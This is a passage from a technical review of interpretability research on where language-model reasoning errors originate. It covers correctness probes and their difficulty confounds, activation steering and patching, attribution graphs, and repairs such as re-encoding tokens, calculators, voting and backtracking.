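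The experiment covers one kind of step in an easy task that the model may be able to do without any working. Still, it shows that inserting an error can change the process being tested. A model may rely on a line of working while it is correct and bypass it once someone changes a digit. A single patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a step does not matter, and a diagnosis should include the results for every layer, not only the most striking result.

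### Layers that cancel each other

A layer can also partly cancel what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to add vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the cosine similarity of independent random vectors would rarely differ from 0 by more than 0.03. Layers further apart did not show this opposition, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

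Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer partly replaced it by writing in the same direction. Among the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others.

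Numbers, dates and punctuation had more of these corrections than ordinary words. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not directly tested, that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next might remove the wrong ones.

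A wrong interpretation at one layer may therefore be temporary and also occur in correct runs. Ablation can be misleading too, because later layers may make up for what was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, so the original component looked much less important than it was. Cancellation could also weaken small steering vectors like those of Han and colleagues, though nobody has checked whether it weakened theirs.

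### Wrong predictions that later layers correct

Sometimes a model's middle layers favour the wrong answer even though its final answer is right. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied this in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test used 278 pairs of short texts that differed in a word such as "not", so that the correct answer changed from one candidate to the other. At each layer ℓ, Deng calculated

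margin(ℓ) = score of candidate 1 − score of candidate 2

DiD(ℓ) = margin in text A − margin in text B

DiD, short for "difference in differences", subtracts one margin from the other to remove any general preference for one of the candidates. Suppose that candidate 1 is correct for text A and candidate 2 for text B, and that a middle layer gives margins of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. DiD is then −1, so the change of wording moves the margin in the wrong direction at that layer. If the final layer gives 3 and −2, DiD ends at 5 and both answers are correct. Deng calls this temporary error a wrong-dip and looked for it between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers.

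The logit lens alone could have produced this pattern, so Deng also copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt to see which answer they led to. These states pushed the model towards the wrong answer too, but the size of the effect could differ greatly between the two methods. For Llama, the logit lens gave a dip of 0.72, while the copied states gave 0.023. This difference matters for *Fragile Reasoning*, which used the plain logit lens to compare divergence layers across model families.

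Deng then tested whether the late layers made the correction by switching off the contributions of the last 15% of layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the main test fell only from 98% to 95%, but the losses were concentrated in the pairs with large dips. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11.0% changed to a wrong answer, compared with none of the third with the smallest. On sentences about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The late layers therefore correct some answers, though most answers stayed correct without them.

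Training can make the dips larger without reducing accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 100% accuracy on unseen test sentences, but its dip, measured with copied states, grew from 0.129 to 0.360. When Deng added a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers, accuracy was again 100% and the dip shrank to 0.043. These results come from one author, mostly from single training runs, and mainly from short texts with one-token answers, so it is unclear how common such dips are in long reasoning.

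A failed run and its matched correct run may both have the wrong answer at layer 15, in which case they differ in whether the later layers corrected it. Someone who examined only the failed run could mistakenly conclude that the failure began at layer 15. Patching the late-layer outputs from the correct run into the failed one, while leaving the middle layers alone, would test whether the later layers account for the difference. Later layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Datta and colleagues' letter-counting tests, the last layers seemed to suppress a correct count.

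## What hidden states reveal about an error, and what they do not

Tracing an error by comparing activations requires a correct run as well as the failed one, but a trained correctness probe needs only a single attempt. The probe uses the hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and position) to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. Such probes often score well, but a high score does not establish that the model has detected its own error or that changing the same activations would correct it.

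### Training and judging a correctness probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 100 mathematics problems. The researchers labelled each solution by its final answer and recorded the hidden state at its last token in several layers. For each layer they fitted a logistic regression:

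P(error | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, rescaled so that each entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training examples. The vector w holds one weight per entry, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training penalizes large weights because thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in only 100 examples.

They chose the layer by cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the problems, scoring the rest, and rotating until every problem has been in the scored part. Choosing the best of several layers flatters the winner, so a fair test needs problems that played no part in the choice. Yuan and colleagues used 200 such problems and give results on them for five of the nine models:

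| Model | Problems solved | Depth of best layer | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 75% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 25% | 0.94 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 57% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 43% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 81% | 0.76 | not given |
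| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 50% | 0.96 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 80% | 0.98 | not given |

The paper's headline AUROC of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B, the only model that scored above 0.9 on new problems. Yuan and colleagues place the signal at 70 to 85% of the network's depth, but the best layer fell in that range for only three of the nine models.

The last row is odd because the largest model solved the fewest problems. Yuan and colleagues limited each chain of thought to 512 new tokens. If the 72-billion-parameter model often reached this limit, its unfinished solutions would have counted as wrong, and a probe on the last token could have scored well by distinguishing finished solutions from unfinished ones. They don't report how many solutions the limit cut off.

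A probe may also pick up something plain from the text. To check this, Yuan and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the words of the first step, using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the probe on the hidden state at the end of that step. They conclude that the model detects its errors from the start and conceals them. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.55 after wrong solutions and 4.87 after right ones.

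This reads too much into the numbers. A word counter cannot check a calculation, so it is a weak test of how much the text reveals. A model that rates nearly everything 4 or 5 may just be bad at rating. Yuan and colleagues add that the first step gives 98% of the full solution's performance, but that figure compares 0.787 with 0.800, both measured on 89 solutions, and not with the headline score of 0.95. They do not explain why the full-solution score was so much lower on this sample.

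### The problem or the attempt

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about the attempt itself. Suppose a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and a test has equal numbers of both. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy will rank a random correct attempt above a random wrong one 81% of the time and tie 18% of the time. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90. But it gives the same score to every attempt at a given problem, so its AUROC for separating correct from wrong attempts at that problem is 0.50.

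Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a formula:

AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

The weight λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. When each problem has only one attempt, as in the test that produced the 0.95, λ is 0 and the AUROC depends entirely on comparisons between different problems. Bulut also measured how well difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. Scoring each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions only by whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.87.

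Yuan and colleagues did run a control for difficulty. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and, for the problems with both right and wrong solutions, compared the probe's scores. They report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, d converts to an AUROC:

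AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The conversion gives:

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | d | Implied AUROC | AUROC across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.76 (cross-validation) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

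Yuan and colleagues give a range of d up to 0.83 in their text, but the largest value in their table is 0.69. An AUROC of 0.95 would require a d of about 2.3. Difficulty therefore probably accounts for much of the headline result, though its share seems to vary, since the gap is large for Qwen2.5-3B and small for Qwen2.5-7B. These estimates are rough because they rest on a few problems each, and the probes were trained on greedy solutions but tested on sampled ones, which may have lowered their performance. For the distilled reasoning model, the probe gave wrong solutions lower error scores than right ones, but with 14 problems this could easily be chance.

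The result for the first step has no such control, and a similar probe fell to chance when Bulut added one. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut rebuilt that kind of probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using a public collection with 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. Its AUROC was 0.85 across problems, but 0.50 within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect solutions.

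Bulut then trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, so that it could learn only from differences between attempts at the same problem. It was still at chance after four tokens and reached 0.56 after 32. Most of this small signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

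Hidden states late in a solution may contain more information about the attempt, but the text may contain that information too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question from a model that passes its state through the same layers repeatedly. Over 237 pairs, a probe of the hidden states ranked the right answer higher 71% of the time, and a TF-IDF classifier using the text of the same 48 tokens did so 76% of the time.

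### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues next tried four ways of using their probe to raise accuracy, and describe all four as failures. They failed for different reasons, and only two changed the model's activations.

The simplest use was to select among finished solutions. The model solved each problem 12 times, and the probe picked the solution with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote, while 88% of the problems had at least one correct solution. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe reached 70%, below the 72% for a random pick. These results are poor, but they are unrelated to whether the signal is causal. Choosing among solutions to one problem requires ranking attempts at equal difficulty, which the probe can be expected to do badly given the small values of d.

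The self-correction test has a different weakness, which is that the models could seldom repair a wrong solution even when prompted at the right time. Asking them to review every solution lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. Asking them to review only solutions with wrong answers, as a perfect probe would allow, raised accuracy by 1 point, so a better probe could not have helped much.

For steering, Yuan and colleagues subtracted part of the hidden state along the probe's weight vector while the model was writing:

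h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

The vector ŵ is w scaled to length 1. Steering with α = 1 removes the component along ŵ, and steering with α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Qwen2.5-3B scored 53% without steering, 55 or 56% for α between 0.5 and 5, and 47% at α = 8. Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 60 and 62%, then rose to 64% at α = 8. These differences are small, and the paper gives no intervals for them.

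The steering direction itself may also be flawed. Yuan and colleagues fitted the probe to rescaled hidden states, so the equivalent direction in the model's original activations is w with each entry divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation. Their formula and the simplified code they print apply w to the raw hidden state without that correction. If the full code does the same, they steered along a somewhat different direction from the one that predicted errors.

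### What incoherent output can show

The last experiment was patching, which Yuan and colleagues consider their strongest test of cause. For problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, they took hidden states from a correct solution and either substituted them for the states in a new attempt or blended the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction.

| Change | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
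|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, 30% from the correct solution | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, 50% from the correct solution | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

They stress the drop to 0%, where the output became incoherent, and conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate an error but cannot correct it.

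The collapse is better evidence that the patch was crude. An equal blend did more damage than full replacement in both models, which is hard to explain if the correct solution's states were simply useless. One possible explanation is that the average of two working states is a state the network never produces on its own. A hidden state also carries information about the words around it, so a state from another solution can contradict the text the model has written. Once the output is incoherent, the experiment cannot show what the error signal would have done in a working model.

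A simple control would blend states from one correct solution into another correct attempt. If that also produced nonsense, errors would not be the cause.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model fit the conclusion even less well. Full replacement left its accuracy unchanged. Subtracting the error direction raised it from 33% to 47%, but that gain is too small to count as a success. All of this model's figures are multiples of one-fifteenth, so the test probably covered 15 attempts, and the gain would then be two extra correct answers.

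In these experiments, none of the four methods reliably improved accuracy. A stronger claim about cause would require changes small enough to leave the output fluent, a comparison with random directions of the same size, and counts of how many answers each change corrected and how many it made wrong.

### Steering on medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, meets most of those requirements. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions ten times each and produced 34,532 wrong solutions, which Liu sorted into types:

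- **Overthinking (31.0%):** the model answered this question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts, but not in this one.
- **Reasoning chain break (34.5%):** the facts are mostly right, but the logic connecting them is not.
- **Knowledge deficit (21.5%):** the solution contains wrong medical facts.

The remaining 13.0% were unclear. "Overthinking" is a loose name. Liu also required these solutions to be longer than 200 tokens, but more than 99% of all wrong solutions were that long, so in practice the label means that the model occasionally fails on a question it usually gets right.

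Liu trained a probe on the last token of each solution to separate overthinking from the other two types. It was right 71.6% of the time, when always guessing "other" would have been right 66.7% of the time. It recognized only 34% of the overthinking cases but 90% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 62%. (The abstract gives the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the body of the paper does not.)

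All wrong solutions to an overthinking question get the same label, so the probe might again be detecting difficulty. Liu found little signal at the end of the prompt, where balanced accuracy was 54.4%, and takes this as evidence against that explanation. It is some evidence, but a question's difficulty for the model could become detectable only after the model has started working on it.

To steer the model, Liu subtracted the average hidden state for a failure type from the average for correct solutions, then added the resulting direction to the residual stream while the model answered 1,273 new questions. None of 29 variants, which differed in direction, layer and strength, significantly improved accuracy. Directions specific to each failure type changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4. The component shared by the three directions lowered it by 12.1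 points.

Steering did change 38 to 56% of the answers in three versions that Liu examined more closely. Specific steering corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17.4% of the right ones, which cancelled out because there were about twice as many right answers. The same code could also make the model refuse more borderline requests, at best 9 of 50 instead of 4, so the code worked. But refusing is a single decision at the start of a response and is probably much easier to influence than a chain of medical reasoning.

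Removing the overthinking direction entirely lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 answers but making 177 correct ones wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, whereas removing a random direction raised it by 0.3 points on average across ten such directions. The overthinking direction therefore affects the answers and is not merely a readout. Liu found that, on average, 88% of each failure direction lies along the part common to all three. Subtracting one may therefore disturb reasoning that the model needs whether or not it is about to fail.

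Liu's one success came from a small neural network trained to move each hidden state towards the average for correct solutions, using a correction that depends on the state. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). The network corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests that one fixed direction is not enough, but it is a single comparison, and the unaltered model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

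### Good probes and useful directions

The direction a probe finds is not necessarily the best one for steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for a better one in a model with 3 million parameters, small enough to test at every attention head and layer. They trained it on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model wrote out its search and marked each point where it returned to an earlier state.

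The puzzle provides better labels than most reasoning tasks because a program can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable from a given state without going back. Probes could read this reachability, and could also predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then built directions from the probes, from differences between average activations, and by adjusting a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely. None consistently improved the model's reasoning. This result is more convincing than a failure to steer with probe weights alone, because it includes vectors adjusted directly for correct answers. However, a tiny model trained on one puzzle may store correctness differently from a large one.

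Changing a model's activations can also help when a probe on them performs poorly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) covers 25 tasks and uses probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" hidden states. For Qwen 2.5 7B on a task about judging causes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Yet directions built from the same states raised accuracy on that task to 86%, higher than the model reached with a chain of thought. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to whether changing the activations will help.

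### Classifying a step by the computation behind it

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to the cause of an error by recording how the parts of Llama 3.1 8B influenced one another during a reasoning step. They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

They first replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which is trained to produce roughly the same output using 131,072 features, only 128 of which are active at a time. Because so few are active, some features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as multiplication. At the end of each reasoning step, they drew an attribution graph, which links the input tokens to the active features and then to the candidate next tokens, with a weight for each influence. A classifier then used summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of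 active features, their strength and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the step was correct.

The steps came from logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and the word problems of GSM8K. After the first wrong step in a solution, Zhao and colleagues discarded the rest, because a later step can be valid in itself but rest on a wrong number. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test material:

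| | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV trained on logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| CRV trained on word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Best method using only output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary probe on hidden states | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CRV did best whenever it was trained and tested on the same kind of task. Even so, it is far from dependable, because catching 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps meant also flagging 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so in 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and wrongly flag about 3,700 correct steps.

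The ordinary probe scored surprisingly far below the 0.95 that Yuan and colleagues reported. The setups differ, since this probe judged single steps and used the average hidden state of a step instead of the state at the last token. For logic and word problems, its best layer was layer 0, the token embeddings, so its input contained little more than the words in the step. A stronger probe might have narrowed the gap.

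CRV transferred badly between tasks, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different signatures in different kinds of reasoning. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the poor transfer could also come from differences between the tasks themselves. A word problem produces a different graph from a bare expression even when both steps are correct, so a rule learned on one may fail on the other even if errors arise in the same way in both. It would be useful to compare the same wrong addition in a word problem and in a bare expression.

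To test whether individual features caused errors, the researchers changed them one at a time. They show two corrections, both in arithmetic. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding the other 7 first. The researchers traced this error to a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and reached the right answer, 147. For −(5 + 4 × 9), the model reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead and got the right answer, −41.

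These cases show that one feature can decide which operation comes next. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how many errors they tried to correct, or what happened when they changed other features, so the success rate is unknown. They also ran the interventions on the model with transcoders, which only approximates the original. The feature in the first example is in the last layer, so setting it to zero may have done little more than stop the model from writing "Multiply". In the word problems of Cheng and colleagues, the operator arrived in the middle layers, so anyone looking for the origin of the error would have to look there or earlier.

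### Whether a probe can identify the kind of error

None of these probes separates mechanical errors from reasoning-level ones. Most predict only whether an answer or a step is wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B had to work out how much milk a herd gives in a week. It found the correct daily total of 260 litres but multiplied it by 30 instead of 7, and the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93. Yuan and colleagues call this an arithmetic error, but the model multiplied correctly (260 × 30 is 7,800) and used the wrong number of days. It may have retrieved the wrong number, which would be a mechanical error, or planned for a month, which would be a reasoning-level error. The score would be high in either case.

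The closest work to a probe for types of error is Liu, which sorted wrong solutions into overthinking, broken logic and missing knowledge with 51.5% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. But these categories do not correspond to stages of processing. A solution could contain a false medical fact because the early layers failed to assemble a drug name, because the model never learned the correct fact, or because it had stored the fact but did not retrieve it. The labels are also uncertain, since two language models agreed less than half of the time on which solutions had broken logic.

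*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT that predict how the model continues after someone alters a step of its working, including whether it bypasses the error or carries it forward. These probes don't show where an error came from. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a detector trained on some types of inserted error also works on a type it has never seen, with scores above 0.91 for every model and type. This is good for detection, but it suggests that the detector relies on something the types have in common, whereas diagnosis needs features that differ between them. The paper states that it has no classifier for the type of error.

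The layer at which a probe works best shows where information about an error has become easy for a linear classifier to read, but not where the error began. A probe on the last token may detect an error only in the middle or late layers even though the error began in the first few, as with the divergence that Han and colleagues measured at the position of the answer.

Busigin and Pinter's probe for word assembly avoids this problem by reading layer 2 at the word itself, but it predicts whether the model assembled the word, not whether the answer will be wrong. A probe for the origin of errors would need to be trained on wrong answers whose origin someone had already established by intervention. Some would be answers that become right when the same text is tokenized differently, and others would be answers that become right when a step of the working is corrected. Both groups would have to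 come from the same problems, or the probe could again learn to recognize the problem rather than the origin of the error.

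## Choosing a repair to match the origin

The simplest response to a wrong answer is to run the model again. This fixes some errors but not others, because each new attempt repeats part of the earlier computation.

### What a new attempt can change

A model computes the same activations for a prompt's tokens on every attempt, apart from small rounding differences. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the response cannot change those activations. Randomness enters only when the decoding rule picks the response's tokens. If the early layers fail to assemble a word in the prompt, every attempt therefore starts from the same poor representation. A reasoning mistake depends on tokens the model sampled, so another attempt may avoid it.

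In the letter-counting tests, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning setting off miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" in all 100 attempts, which fits this argument. The fault may have been in the counting rather than the reading, but another 100 attempts would hardly have helped either way.

The argument predicts that success will be rare, which is weaker than saying it will never happen. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

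1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 97% when p is 0.3 and 1% when p is 0.001. A model that assembles a word poorly may still sometimes give the right answer, so an occasional success does not rule out a mechanical error. The argument also applies only to errors in reading the prompt, because if a model misreads digits in its own working, another attempt may write different digits there.

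Repeated failure doesn't prove that an error is mechanical either. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) points out that a model that misreads a question tends to misread it the same way every time. Agreement among its answers then shows that they are stable, but not that they are correct. A model without a suitable method will also keep failing, even if its early layers have assembled every word.

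### Writing around a misread word

The strongest evidence against relying on this argument is that GPT-5.4, with reasoning on, answered every question in the same letter-counting test correctly. When a model writes a word out as "r, a, s, p" and so on, each letter becomes its own token, so the early layers no longer have to recover it from a larger one. GPT-3.5 did something similar for numbers when it restated a sum with commas before solving it.

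Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, measured the cost of this on ten practical tasks that require exact reading of characters but little other reasoning. The table shows three groups of results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a low and a high setting for how much it reasons:

| Task | Correct, low | Correct, high | Tokens, low | Tokens, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 86% | 98% | 1,447 | 3,768 |
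| Restoring text with corrupted characters | 20% | 47% | 619 | 3,325 |
| Encoding and decoding Morse and Caesar ciphers | 14% | 38% | 3,404 | 24,118 |

The higher setting helped each time but used between 2.6 and 7.1 times as many tokens. Most of the cipher answers were still wrong. Some of the gain may come from checking the result rather than from spelling. Hou and colleagues also found that accuracy eventually falls again as the reasoning gets longer.

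Smaller models benefited much less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% at reconstructing a text from a log of keystrokes, while four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters all scored 0%. Two of those four had learned to reason by training on R1's output.

Spelling out a word also requires that the model has learned its spelling. Tang and colleagues found thousands of tokens that Llama-3.1-8B could not even repeat. For words like these, a longer chain adds no better information about the spelling. A larger model may not help with tokenization problems either. *Say Anything but This* (2026) traces some failures on a replacement task to strings that can be spelled by several token sequences, and reports that these failures persisted in larger models.

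Resampling and reasoning at length are different repairs, although neither changes the prompt. Even if reasoning fixes the answer, the original fault may have been in the input.

### Re-encoding at run time

Changing the tokens changes the input directly and requires no training. The clearest success was regrouping digits from the right, which nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit sums. Zheng and colleagues also gave Llama one token per character on two less obvious tasks. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.4% when finding words whose first letters spell a given acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% when choosing the correct description of a piece of code.

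The same encoding lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 68.2% to 44.2%. It even lowered the score on CUTE, which largely tests spelling and the handling of letters, from 68.0% to 52.7%. Re-encoding every prompt, or even every prompt about letters, would therefore be a mistake. It is more cautious to re-encode only the number or word on which the answer depends, and to test the change on similar problems first. Zheng and colleagues leave the automatic choice of an encoding to future work.

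Another option is to tokenize the same prompt in several ways. *Improving Self Consistency in LLMs through Probabilistic Tokenization* (2024) proposes giving each attempt a different valid tokenization and taking a majority vote. Unlike ordinary resampling, this changes the prompt's activations, so it could in principle correct a mechanical error as well as a wrong reasoning step. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports significant benchmark gains from weighting several tokenizations in three small models. Such gains are not enough to tell which kind of error the method corrected, because different inputs also lead to more varied reasoning.

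### Adding words to the vocabulary

A more permanent change is to give the model new tokens for words that its tokenizer splits. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies this for languages whose words are split into many tokens. For example, Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same content in English.

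Mehta and colleagues started from the method of Kaplan and colleagues, which takes the activation from the earliest layer at which the model can repeat a split word and converts it into an embedding for a new token. Further training then adjusts only the embeddings. Mehta and colleagues noticed that models also assemble parts of words. For "Layla", split into "L" + "ay" + "la", the model has assembled "Lay" at the first layer and the whole name at the fifth. Their extension, FragMend, adds these parts to the vocabulary too, so it can use fewer tokens for words that never appeared in the sample used to choose the new tokens.

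From 1,000 text sequences, FragMend found two to three times as many new tokens as the original method, and it increased token savings for Burmese up to threefold. Compared with the original method, accuracy on topic classification and reading comprehension fell only slightly for many languages in non-Latin scripts, but it fell consistently for languages the model had barely learned, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. Choosing new tokens by frequency instead caused losses of over 60% in some languages.

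The method is limited as a repair for mechanical errors because it adds only words and parts of words that the model can already assemble, leaving out the ones whose assembly fails. It shortens the input, reduces the compute needed to process it, and may free the early layers for other work, but Mehta and colleagues did not test it on spelling or arithmetic errors. Larger tokens could even make letters harder to count.

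### Byte-level models and tools that read the text

Models that read characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text) avoid a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. Some recent designs group bytes into patches of varying size to keep the input manageable. But this repair means training or adopting another model, and Hou and colleagues note that even token-free models struggle with character-level tasks. Removing the tokenizer gives a model access to the letters but does not teach it to count them. Reading bytes also treats languages unequally, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

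For counting, an ordinary program is simpler. A line of code that counts the r's in "raspberry" works on the characters and cannot miss one inside a token. But if the model writes that line and miscopies the word, the program will count the letters in the wrong word. An application can prevent this by passing the user's original text straight to the program, so the model only has to choose the operation and the letter.

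### Calculators and code for execution slips

Programs are also the obvious repair for slips in arithmetic. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model can write an expression between special markers while it reasons, after which a calculator inserts the result and the model continues. The table gives the share of 1,024 new puzzles solved on one attempt:

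| Training | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% |

The calculator may not account for all of the improvement. To create the examples that taught the model to use it, Xu and Wang corrected wrong steps in the original solutions and added continuations that reached the right answer, so the model also learned from better solutions. Training it on the same corrected solutions without a calculator would separate the two effects.

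A calculator also can't tell whether the model has chosen the right sum. Errors of planning became much more common in the puzzles with four numbers. Hegde gives a good example from GSM8K, in which ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote:

1. 16 × 3 = 48
2. 48 − 3 = 45
3. 45 − 4 = 41
4. 2 × 41 = 82

Every equation is true, but the first step does not belong in the solution, and the correct answer is $18. Hegde found no false equation in 67.1% of the model's wrong solutions, so a calculator would have had nothing to correct in them.

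Changing the network's components can correct slips that a calculator can't, such as recalling the wrong name. RASteer amplifies reliable attention heads, and TCR switches off harmful ones. Both need access to the model's activations and work on tasks where someone has already found the relevant heads. For plain arithmetic, a calculator is more dependable and works with hosted models. If translating the model's working into code gives the right answer, as in the tests by Shrestha and colleagues, running the code also repairs the error.

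### Voting and backtracking

Fresh attempts should help most when the failure begins with a bad turn in the reasoning. Majority voting takes the most common answer from several attempts, so it needs no judge. On a question with only two possible answers, a vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. With many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with a smaller share, as long as the wrong attempts are spread across different answers. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B, voting clearly beat both picking an attempt at random and using the probe to pick one.

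Backtracking keeps the sound part of a failed attempt and replaces the rest. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called Thought-ICS. The model writes one step at a time, ending each with a marker. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model rereads its numbered steps and names the first faulty one. The program then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. In the comparison method, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought and had to quote the faulty passage.

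They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. A prefix counted as clean if it stopped before the first error. The models chose clean prefixes 60 to 80% of the time with separate steps and 30 to 45% of the time with ordinary chains. Three other language models identified the first error, but they named the same step in only 51% of cases. When they disagreed, the earliest step named became the reference. The percentages are therefore better for comparing the two methods than for judging either one alone, and even the comparison is imperfect because the models had to identify a step in one method and quote a passage in the other.

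Resampling from an error-free prefix corrected the answer two to four times as often as resampling from one that still contained an error. This supports the idea that later steps depend on the faulty one. But easier problems may explain part of the difference, since a model may be better at both finding and correcting its errors on them.

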